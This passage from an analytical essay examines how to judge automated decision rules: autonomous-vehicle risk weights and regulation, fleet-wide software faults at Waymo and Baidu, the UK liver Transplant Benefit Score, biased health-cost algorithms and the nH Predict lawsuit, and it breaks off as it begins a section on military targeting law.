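The scoring curves help to explain why the driver's impatience outweighed the other concerns. With the second paper's settings, following for ten seconds longer than the driver tolerates cuts the driver's score to 0.14, while the policymaker's score is still 0.67 when the car is two metres over the centre line. Under the first paper's formula, the cyclist's safety score rises only from 0.22 to 0.27 when the car is one and a half metres away instead of half a metre. These curves act as moral weights even when the stated weights are equal, so a reviewer should test them too.

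Suryana and colleagues do not claim to have found the right weights, and they acknowledge that the alarm signals a conflict without resolving it. Their approach is still useful because a developer has to explain why the car overrode the policymaker, and a reviewer can see which number to dispute. Suryana and colleagues also suggest that approval authorities could use the scores to assess a car without seeing its source code, though this would give only a rough picture because many different weights lead to the same path.

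### Who must approve a rule

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a moral decision rule before a car uses it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to meet the standards.

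Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, is testing the limits of that system. Tesla began commercial service with a few of the cars in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the process and data behind the company's certification, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes. According to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026), Zoox requested an exemption for its own car without a steering wheel and received approval in July, but Tesla did not request one. NHTSA is proposing to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive.

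A week after opening the inquiry, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla replied, but the public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

The inquiry is about vehicle standards, so Tesla could satisfy NHTSA on every point without anyone outside the company learning how much room a Cybercab leaves a cyclist or what it does after hitting someone. Self-certification works best where a standard gives a clear test, such as whether a pedal exists. No comparable federal standard specifies how a vehicle should share risk between a passenger and a pedestrian, so a company has nothing to certify against.

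A reviewer who is independent of the team that wrote a rule, and who has access to its weights and thresholds, should confirm the test results before the rule is approved. A public authority should also approve any priority that shifts risk between groups, after hearing from the people who would bear the added risk. Requiring these steps for every software update would delay urgent repairs, so a regulator could set a limit in advance, such as a 5 percent rise in any group's estimated risk, and require new approval only for updates that exceed it.

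### Partial validation of a contested verdict

Some rules that reach the approving authority will cover cases with no agreed answer. For example, no test can show whether the AV should swerve towards the bystander to avoid the stalled car, but tests can still rule out some ways of handling the case.

An autonomous car's choices should at least be consistent. If it swerves when a bystander is on the left, it should also swerve in the mirror image of the scene, provided that the road and the risks are the same. It should not change its choice because the bystander looks poor, or because the software labels a different path as the default. A car that fails any of these tests has a fault under any plausible moral theory, but passing them does not show that its choices are right.

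A team can check the rule against several moral theories, mainly to find options that all of them accept, such as having an autonomous vehicle drive slowly enough to stop behind a stalled car. The team can also see where the theories still disagree about the rule, which may be only a small part of it.

Whatever the developers choose, they should disclose it. Menon and Alexander argue that developers owe the public information about ethically motivated trade-offs, and that a company that puts passengers ahead of pedestrians must tell both groups. A company can publish what a rule does, including its estimated effect on each group, and keep the code private if it worries that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or invite people to exploit the cars.

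Finally, a body with the authority to decide should choose between the remaining options, explain its choice and set a date to review it. The rule would then be legitimate but could still be wrong, so the body should also record the main objections and what evidence would lead it to reconsider.

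## Estimating how far a wrong rule's harm can spread

A rule can pass every test and still be wrong, so whoever approves it should estimate how much harm it could do before anyone corrects it. A rough estimate is N × e × q × h × T, where N is the number of cars that run the rule, e is how many times a week each car meets a situation the rule covers, q is the chance that the rule gets it wrong, h is the harm each error does, and T is the number of weeks until the company fixes the rule.

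Suppose 3,000 cars each meet a situation twice a week, the rule for it fails once in 1,000 times, and one failure in 100 injures somebody. That makes six errors a week and about three injuries a year. If the fleet were ten times as large and the fault lasted five years, it would injure about 156 people at the same failure rates.

### How a small fault grows

Copying raises N, because one software release can put the same wrong rule into every car a company owns. Some events also trigger a shared fault in many cars at once. This may not change the yearly total, but it concentrates the harm in one place at one time, so ambulances and repair crews can't keep up.

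Harm takes longer to detect when it is thinly spread. Judging by Waymo's own figures, its cars have two or three injury crashes a week. If a new rule raised that rate by 10 percent, the increase would stand out from chance only after nearly three years and about 400 crashes, about 40 of them caused by the rule. If a rule doubled the rate, the increase would be detectable within weeks.

People can also learn to exploit a cautious rule, which raises e. Suppose stepping into the road saves someone a minute and, as in the Cruise calculation, a severe injury is as bad as a million minutes of delay. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance of severe injury is below one in a million. So the person would do better to wait for human drivers if they would cause such an injury once in 10,000 times, but not for AVs that would do so once in 10 million times.

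As more people did this, cars would brake hard more often, endangering the people behind them. Someone who mistook a human-driven car for an AV one time in 20 would run a risk of about five in a million, five times what the minute is worth. If the company then made its cars less likely to stop, the new rule would endanger people who had learned the old one. People don't calculate these risks at the kerb, and the argument is a prediction based on incentives rather than crash records. It is still a reason to watch how people behave around a cautious car after its release, because earlier tests can't show what people will learn.

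Lock-in keeps a rule in use after people know it is faulty. A company loses fares whenever it takes cars off the road, and city officials may not want to lose robotaxis that residents rely on. A law can also lock in a faulty rule. If it requires cars to stop whenever their software is uncertain, a company that finds a better fallback has to wait for legislators to change the law.

### The arithmetic of a shared rule

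When many cars share a fault, a common-mode failure can be far worse than the average suggests. Suppose 3,000 drivers meet the same event, such as a city-wide power cut, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging it. About 30 will err, give or take 5. If 3,000 cars instead share one rule that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for this event, the expected number of errors is still 30, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 3,000 cars will err together.

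| | 3,000 independent drivers | 3,000 cars with one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that nobody errs | About 1 in 12 trillion | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that all 3,000 err | Effectively zero | 1 in 100 |

Someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent between the two. But a city's hospitals can probably treat the victims of 30 crashes and could not treat those of 3,000, so some of the people hurt in the larger event would die of injuries that doctors could normally treat.

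Real fleets lie somewhere between the two columns, because cars that share a rule still see different scenes. But even if a shared fault accounts for only a tenth of the 1 percent error rate, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every car errs at once. Independent errors would almost never produce even 100 simultaneous failures.

### Why a fleet may still be safer

The same arithmetic also supports the best argument for fleets, which is that one update can repair every car, while no one can send an update to drivers. Suppose the event happens 100 times. The drivers make about 3,000 errors in total, because another 30 of them err at each event. The shared rule also averages 3,000 errors if nobody ever corrects it, but only 30 if the company repairs it after the first event.

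Defenders of AVs can add that fleets record their errors, while most human errors go unrecorded. Human drivers' errors aren't independent either, since many drivers drink, look at their phones or yield less readily to some pedestrians than to others.

The advantage depends on the company noticing the fault, finding its cause and repairing it properly. The best public record for checking this concerns Waymo cars' encounters with school buses.

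### School buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this happened because the software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move it to clear the path.

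Both rules are defensible, but the software ranked them wrongly. The rule against holding up buses had been in place for some time without causing this problem, until a release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. An approval process that covered only changes to moral priorities would probably have let that release through.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that exposed the fault |
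| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches every affected car, in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

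Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin school district's letter listed 19 incidents, including one in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

The record partly supports the claim that fleets learn from their errors. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event of 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. But Waymo recognised only in retrospect that the September event was the first of its kind. NHTSA told the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it began investigating because of a media report. School buses in Austin also carry cameras that film passing vehicles. There is usually no such camera when a car passes a cyclist too closely, so a fault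 that causes close passes could last much longer.

The speed of the repair supports the defenders more clearly. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 13 days, eight weeks after the first known event. It said the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's schools reported five more incidents that November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

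The incidents continued into the new year. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix changed how the car ranked two rules, so it could not prevent the worker's mistake.

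Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, four before the Waymo car moved and one that had been behind it. This is good evidence that people make the same error, sometimes several at once. It doesn't show whether people or Waymo cars make it more often, since investigators chose the incident because of what the Waymo car did.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened its query into the remedy, noting that most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

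That majority is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. Waymo's cars ran the faulty release widely for about nine weeks, and almost 51 more weeks passed before the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 85 percent of the incidents would have come after the fix. A bare majority would mean the rate had fallen by about four-fifths.

However, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. If the incidents also stopped then, those after the fix happened within about 15 weeks, and about 62 percent of all incidents would fall in that period if the rate had not changed. A majority after the fix would then be consistent with a fix that did little at first and later changes that did more. Monthly counts of incidents and of the buses the cars met would distinguish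 between these explanations.

The school-bus record therefore supports a weaker version of the defenders' argument. Waymo distributed the repair quickly, but the repair fixed only one of at least two causes of the behaviour. In the calculation with 100 events, a repair that works only half the time would leave far more than 30 errors.

### Blocked emergency crews and the San Francisco power cut

A car that stops for too long can also do harm. NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, and asked the companies to present solutions that month. The letter shows that the regulator considers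 the problem serious, but it names no company and gives no counts, so we can't use it to compare the cars with human drivers.

The clearest case of many cars stopping at once came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. The company had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

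Waymo later told a state regulator that its cars had stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stalled more than once. Some accounts misreport the number of stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars. City staff called the company's emergency hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

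San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

A rule that is harmless for one car can fail when hundreds of cars follow it, because they all rely on the same staff. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each worker can answer one request a minute, and each car normally sends one request an hour and waits where it is for the answer. The workers then receive 50 requests a minute and can handle 70.

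Now suppose 800 cars in a blackout each send a request after every ten minutes of driving. The queue grows until the average wait is between 10 and 11 minutes, and about half of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment. Cars in other cities wait just as long, because they share the queue. If the cars in the blackout sent requests half as often, the wait would drop to about three minutes. The request rates are invented, but waits in a queue typically stay short until demand passes capacity and then grow quickly, so a test with 50 cars would have found no problem.

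Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes what went wrong that night, although the rule about when to ask for help was part of the software. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately has trouble doing that.

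Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also shifts risk from people waiting for an ambulance to people crossing at dark junctions. The change may well be right, but Waymo should have to show that it is, because the change relaxes a rule the company introduced for safety.

A fault inside a company's own systems can have a similar result. Reuters (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 after what police called a "system failure". Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions, but police said nobody was injured.

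### What a mass-casualty event would require

None of these fleet-wide faults is known to have killed anyone. Waymo's cars have hurt people in individual crashes, including a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but one injury does not indicate a common-mode failure. For a shared rule to injure or kill many people directly, several things would have to be true at the same time:

1. Something triggers the fault in many cars within minutes.
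2. The fault makes the cars keep moving when they should stop.
3. People are in their way.
4. The cars' other protections, such as collision avoidance, fail too.
5. Nobody halts the fleet in time.

The fourth condition makes the largest difference. Suppose a fault affects 800 cars at once and one in ten has a person in its path. If a separate collision-avoidance system fails one time in 100, the cars hit about one person, but if that system shares the fault, they hit all 80.

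The school-bus fault made cars move when they should have stayed stopped, but the cars met buses one at a time, and Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting pedestrians still worked fully. The power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, but they stopped. Another recall comes closer to combining unsafe movement with a large number of cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. A storm can flood many roads in one evening, and the danger would be mainly to passengers. Waymo installed an interim remedy in every affected car.

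A wrong rule could more plausibly cause many deaths by delaying help. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut wireless links, leaving the cars unable to reach remote staff.

Suppose an earthquake leads to 500 urgent ambulance journeys, stalled robotaxis delay 5 percent of them by 40 minutes, and each delay raises the patient's chance of dying by 10 percentage points. The robotaxis would cause two or three deaths. If a larger fleet delayed half of the journeys, it would cause 25 deaths. These figures are guesses, but a city could replace them with estimates based on its ambulance records and the number of robotaxis on its streets.

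### Limiting the spread

A company can limit N by releasing new software to a few cars first, which catches common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. Waymo's 12 citations over about nine weeks amount to one for every 2,300 weeks of driving by a single car. At that rate, a four-week trial with 30 cars would have had about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one citation, and a four-week trial with 300 cars about 41 percent. Citations undercount the events, so the chance of seeing the fault would be higher, but a small trial could still easily have missed it.

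Companies can improve those odds by basing each stage on encounters instead of time. For example, the software might have to handle 1,000 stopped school buses before it goes to more cars. But staging also delays the benefits of a good update. If an update would prevent one injury a week across the fleet, holding it back from 90 percent of the cars for four weeks allows three or four injuries that the update would have prevented. People who live where the first cars drive also bear more of the risk of an untried rule, so a company should not always begin in the same neighbourhood.

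Rollback, or restoring the previous version, shortens T because engineers can remove a fault before they understand it. The school-bus fault first appeared in the August release, so going back to the earlier one should have stopped it. But that would also have undone the release's other changes, some of which may have prevented crashes. Rollback is also too slow for a blackout, when cars are already stopped in junctions. It works best if the company decides in advance what will trigger it, such as a second car passing a stopped bus, because staff who have just released an update have reasons to wait for more evidence.

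Restricting where the cars drive can serve the same purpose. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during arrival and dismissal. Waymo refused without explaining why, according to CBT News. If its cars did handle buses better than human drivers, replacing them with human-driven taxis could have made the streets more dangerous. But the district was still reporting incidents after the fix, and a restriction for a few hours a day would have been a minor inconvenience compared with hitting a child.

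Using independently developed rules limits how many cars share a fault. Suppose three companies each run 1,000 cars with their own rule, and each rule has a 1 percent chance of being wrong for some event. The average number of cars that err is 30, the same as if all 3,000 shared one rule with that chance of being wrong. But the chance that all 3,000 err drops from one in 100 to one in a million, while the chance that at least 1,000 err rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Separate rules are therefore safer for a city that could cope with 1,000 stalled cars but not 3,000, and riskier for one that could not cope with 1,000.

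Diversity also means validating three rules instead of one, and pedestrians face cars that behave differently for reasons they can't see. Regulation can reduce this diversity. NHTSA has started to develop national performance standards for AVs, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. A standard that required a result, such as clearing the way for an ambulance, would let companies use different methods, whereas one that prescribed the manoeuvre would put the same rule into every fleet.

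Having several companies does not guarantee that their rules are independent, either. Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Baidu's in Wuhan had different software and different triggers, but both fleets stopped in the road. If a city licensed both companies, their cars might block its ambulances in the same way.

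## Judging rules that allocate medical care

After a car crash, investigators can examine the wreck and the recordings. A death on a waiting list leaves much less evidence about the rule that ranked the patients, because everyone on the list was already ill. Someone judging such a rule has to start from its design, with five questions:

1. What did the designers want to maximise?
2. What measurement stands in for that aim?
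3. Over what period does the rule count it?
4. Which patients rank low as a result?
5. How much does a person still decide?

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

NHS Blood and Transplant, the UK's transplant service, considered three aims before it changed its rules for allocating livers in 2018. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, calls them need, utility and benefit. Need gives priority to the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, utility to the patient who would live longest after one, and benefit to the patient who would gain the most time from one. These aims can lead to three different choices of patient, as in this invented example covering the next five years.

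| Patient | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with one | Gain | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,300 | 1,100 | Need |
| B | 900 | 1,700 | 800 | Utility |
| C | 500 | 1,650 | 1,150 | Benefit |

The service chose benefit as its aim. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a simulation comparing the three aims with the old system showed that allocating livers by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximise years of life across the population.

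The Transplant Benefit Score uses two models that statisticians built from the records of earlier patients, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. If S₀(t) is a patient's chance of being alive at time t without a transplant, and S₁(t) is the chance with the liver on offer, the score is the area between the two curves over five years, ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, expressed in days.

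NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out how the score is used when an adult donor has died of brain death:

1. Staff first offer the liver to higher-priority groups, such as people whose livers have suddenly failed.
2. If none of them takes it, a computer picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90 percent chance of picking the list for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10 percent chance of picking the list for other conditions, which ranks people by waiting time.
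3. On the first list, the computer scores everyone whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It uses 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood tests, and six about the donor.
4. Staff offer the liver to the person with the highest score. The surgeon has 45 minutes to respond, and a refusal sends the offer to the next person.

Doctors therefore decide who joins the list and whether to accept a liver, but the score determines who gets the first offer. Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because the local transplant centre chooses the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* shows that 2,389 livers went to patients through the score between March 2018 and September 2025, a little over a third of all liver transplants from deceased donors in that period.

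### Why five years can disadvantage younger patients

The score does not count anything that happens after five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, explains that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, and argues that the limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people.

| | Years alive without a transplant | Years alive with one | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
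|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 2 | 25 (4.3 of the first five) | 2.3 | 23 |
| Aged 65 | 0.7 | 12 (4.3 of the first five) | 3.6 | 11.3 |

The older patient ranks first when outcomes are measured over five years, and the younger one when they are measured over a lifetime. Like a weight in a car's cost function, the time limit looks technical but determines whose interests come first.

A 2024 modelling study, cited by PSC Support, measured the effect using records from Scotland's liver transplant unit. The researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The younger and older groups were equally ill on the UK's standard measure of severity.

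| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with one, out of 1,826 days | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the prediction about life without a transplant. The time limit then prevents younger patients from closing the gap by living longer after a transplant. Someone predicted to live 861 days without a transplant could gain at most 965 days (1,826 − 861), even from an operation certain to succeed, which is less than the typical older patient's gain of 1,317 days.

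In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. The Scottish figures support a somewhat weaker claim. Many younger patients had to reach a severity above 60 before an offer became likely, while some older patients could qualify for one with a severity below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Younger patients can also receive livers through the urgent list or from their local centre.

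A longer period might not put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people with and without transplants over more than five years. The average survival gain was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69 and 3.7 years from 70 onwards. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the method cuts off survival at some point, which undercounts the gain for the young. But the figures suggest that a longer period would remove most of the older patients' advantage without reversing it.

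The prediction about waiting may also be wrong. Patients leave the waiting-list data when they receive a transplant, often because they have become very ill, so the data can make waiting look safer than it is. If doctors used to give transplants to very ill younger patients more often than to very ill older ones, the model would overestimate how long younger patients can wait. The Scottish researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data might limit the score's accuracy.

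### The transplant service's reply and the changes since

According to NHS figures that TechInformed cites from a BBC report, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than people over 60. Agediscrimination.info reports that the transplant service replied that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible.

The early results support that reply. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. According to the Scottish study, death rates had also evened out across ages. A longer wait is less clearly unfair if the people who wait longer are no more likely to die.

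The later results are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, and the pandemic disrupted some of those years. Death rates also don't measure what waiting is like for patients. One patient in PSC Support's statement waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

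The service has changed the score several times. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that an attempt to update the estimates gave unexpected results, which led its statisticians to examine the year of registration used as the baseline. The choice of year can affect who gets a liver, though few patients would think of it as a moral choice. The service put new estimates into use in October 2022. In May 2023, after a committee discussion, it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer, although that factor was statistically significant. It also adjusted the score to correct an unintended effect on people with liver cancer, and PSC Support has asked whether the correction worked.

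A formal review in 2025 went further. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to a draft that recommended a score based on need, quality-of-life measures, an appeals process, a public calculator and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. These proposals would change the scheme's aim as well as its numbers, because it would rank patients by need instead of benefit. PSC Support also complains that the service had left previously agreed adjustments undone for more than five years, so a decision to change the rule may not soon make a difference to patients.

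Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written one of the best-known criticisms of the score, a letter to *The Lancet* titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023). The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the benefit score.

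### Total benefit or priority for the sickest

Some of the criticisms concern facts and others concern values. Better data could show whether a 40-year-old with a given set of blood tests would live 861 days without a transplant, but whether an extra year matters more for someone who has had only 40 is a question of value. The five-year limit raises both kinds of question. A society could choose to stop counting at five years so that people with long lives ahead of them don't always get priority, but the designers seem to have chosen the limit because of the data they had.

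The case for total benefit is that when a liver goes to someone who gains little from it, someone else loses more years of life than the recipient gains. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that ranking patients by benefit could prevent such losses, and that patients with and without cancer could be treated equally under one score. It acknowledges that some people are uncomfortable basing treatment on predicted outcomes.

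The argument for treating the sickest first is that a person about to die has the strongest claim to help, even if someone else would gain more. On Scanlon's view, which compares people's complaints one at a time, that claim can outweigh a larger total benefit. Ranking by need is also easier to explain, and the British Liver Trust points out that doctors can predict who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live long after a transplant. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that without an upper limit on severity, some transplants will be futile.

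Experts also disagree about how well anyone can predict survival after a transplant. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation* says accurate predictions are possible. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* says they are difficult, and gives the difficulty as a reason most countries have traditionally ranked patients by urgency.

Part of the dispute depends on whether people who can wait will get another chance. Suppose one patient will die within a month but would gain four years from a liver, while another can wait two years and would gain ten. Treating the sicker patient first gains four years, plus another ten if the second patient later receives a different liver. On average, this is more than the ten years gained by treating the second patient first if the chance of that later transplant is above 60 percent. Between 59 and 74 percent of UK patients received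 a transplant within a year of joining the list.

This calculation makes the sickest-first rule look better than it is, because the second liver could have gone to someone else. But the benefit score errs in the other direction by comparing each liver with no transplant, as if nobody who missed one offer would get another. The loss from ranking by need should also be smaller in the UK than elsewhere, since doctors there list only people they expect to live at least five years after the operation. The review's move towards ranking by need is therefore reasonable, provided that the service publishes how many years of life it expects to lose by it.

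A health service can also set a priority openly, without using a prediction. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that NHS Blood and Transplant will put urgently ill children ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts from the second week of December 2026. Under the old rules, children came behind adults for these hearts, and urgent cases waited up to five times as long. The service expects a third more child heart transplants. Some adults will presumably wait longer, and the public can debate whether that is right without understanding a statistical model.

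### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The choice of measurement can distort a rule even when everyone agrees on its aim. A well-known example is American software that selected patients with complex health needs for extra help, such as more nursing time. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its use at a large academic hospital. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year and treated high costs as a sign of high need.

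Costs also depend on whether people can get care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to treatment. The software predicted costs well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to receive the same score.

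The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for the programme, and 17.7 percent of them were Black. The researchers then simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent, which measures the size of the disparity, but a new model would not necessarily produce that share. When the researchers trained their own models, the Black share of the top group was 14.1 percent for a model that predicted costs and 26.7 percent for one that predicted chronic illnesses.

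Doctors made the final decision about whom to enrol and could consider patients with lower scores, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily tell that a whole group is ranked too low.

The researchers then worked with the software's manufacturer, which found the same bias in its own national data. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84 percent. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators identified the software as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, and told the company to stop using it unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate. The hospital, the manufacturer and the critics all wanted the extra help to go to the sickest patients, so the correction didn't require anyone to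 settle a moral dispute.

### Predicted recovery times and the end of care

Another UnitedHealth tool, nH Predict, is the subject of a dispute about how much of the decision-making is left to people. It estimates how long patients will need care, such as in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in Minnesota. The patients had belonged to Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public insurance scheme for older people.

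The case has produced allegations, press reports and procedural rulings, which are easy to confuse.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of patients' insurance contracts | Alleged |
| The tool overrode doctors' decisions | Alleged |
| Managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days | Reported by the news outlet STAT from internal documents |
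| Some of the families' claims can proceed | Court ruling, February 2025 |
| UnitedHealth must produce documents in six of seven disputed categories, at least in part | Court order, March 2026 |

UnitedHealth's Optum unit denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson told Becker's that it is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that these decisions follow the government's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

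The 1 percent goal reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* would limit what staff could decide in practice. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no discretion, whatever their job titles. If it applied to an average across many patients, they could have extended one stay only by shortening others. Records of how often staff departed from the prediction, and what happened to those patients, would be better evidence than either side's description of the tool.

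Even an accurate prediction of how long patients will stay would be a poor limit on coverage. If a tool correctly estimates the median stay for a group of patients, half of them need longer. It is sensible to plan a discharge with that estimate, but an insurer that used it to end payment would be misapplying it, because the insurer has to decide what one person needs and the estimate describes a group.

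The litigation was still at an early stage in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) calls the case a "putative class action", meaning the court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for that question, with the families' expert evidence due in September. In August, *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence. Neither order decided whether nH Predict had wrongly ended anyone's care.

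## Judging rules that select military targets

UnitedHealth and the families suing it disagree about whether a prediction informed staff decisions or replaced them. Armies that use software to find targets face the same question under different rules, because an army, unlike a hospital, may lawfully intend to kill. Judging a targeting rule therefore means asking whom it lets an army kill on purpose and how many other people it lets the army kill along with them.

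### Three legal rules and a missing number

The laws of war answer with three rules:

1. Distinction: attackers may aim at fighters and military objects, but not at civilians or civilian buildings.
2. Precautions: they must take all feasible steps to check the target and to reduce harm to civilians.
3. Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

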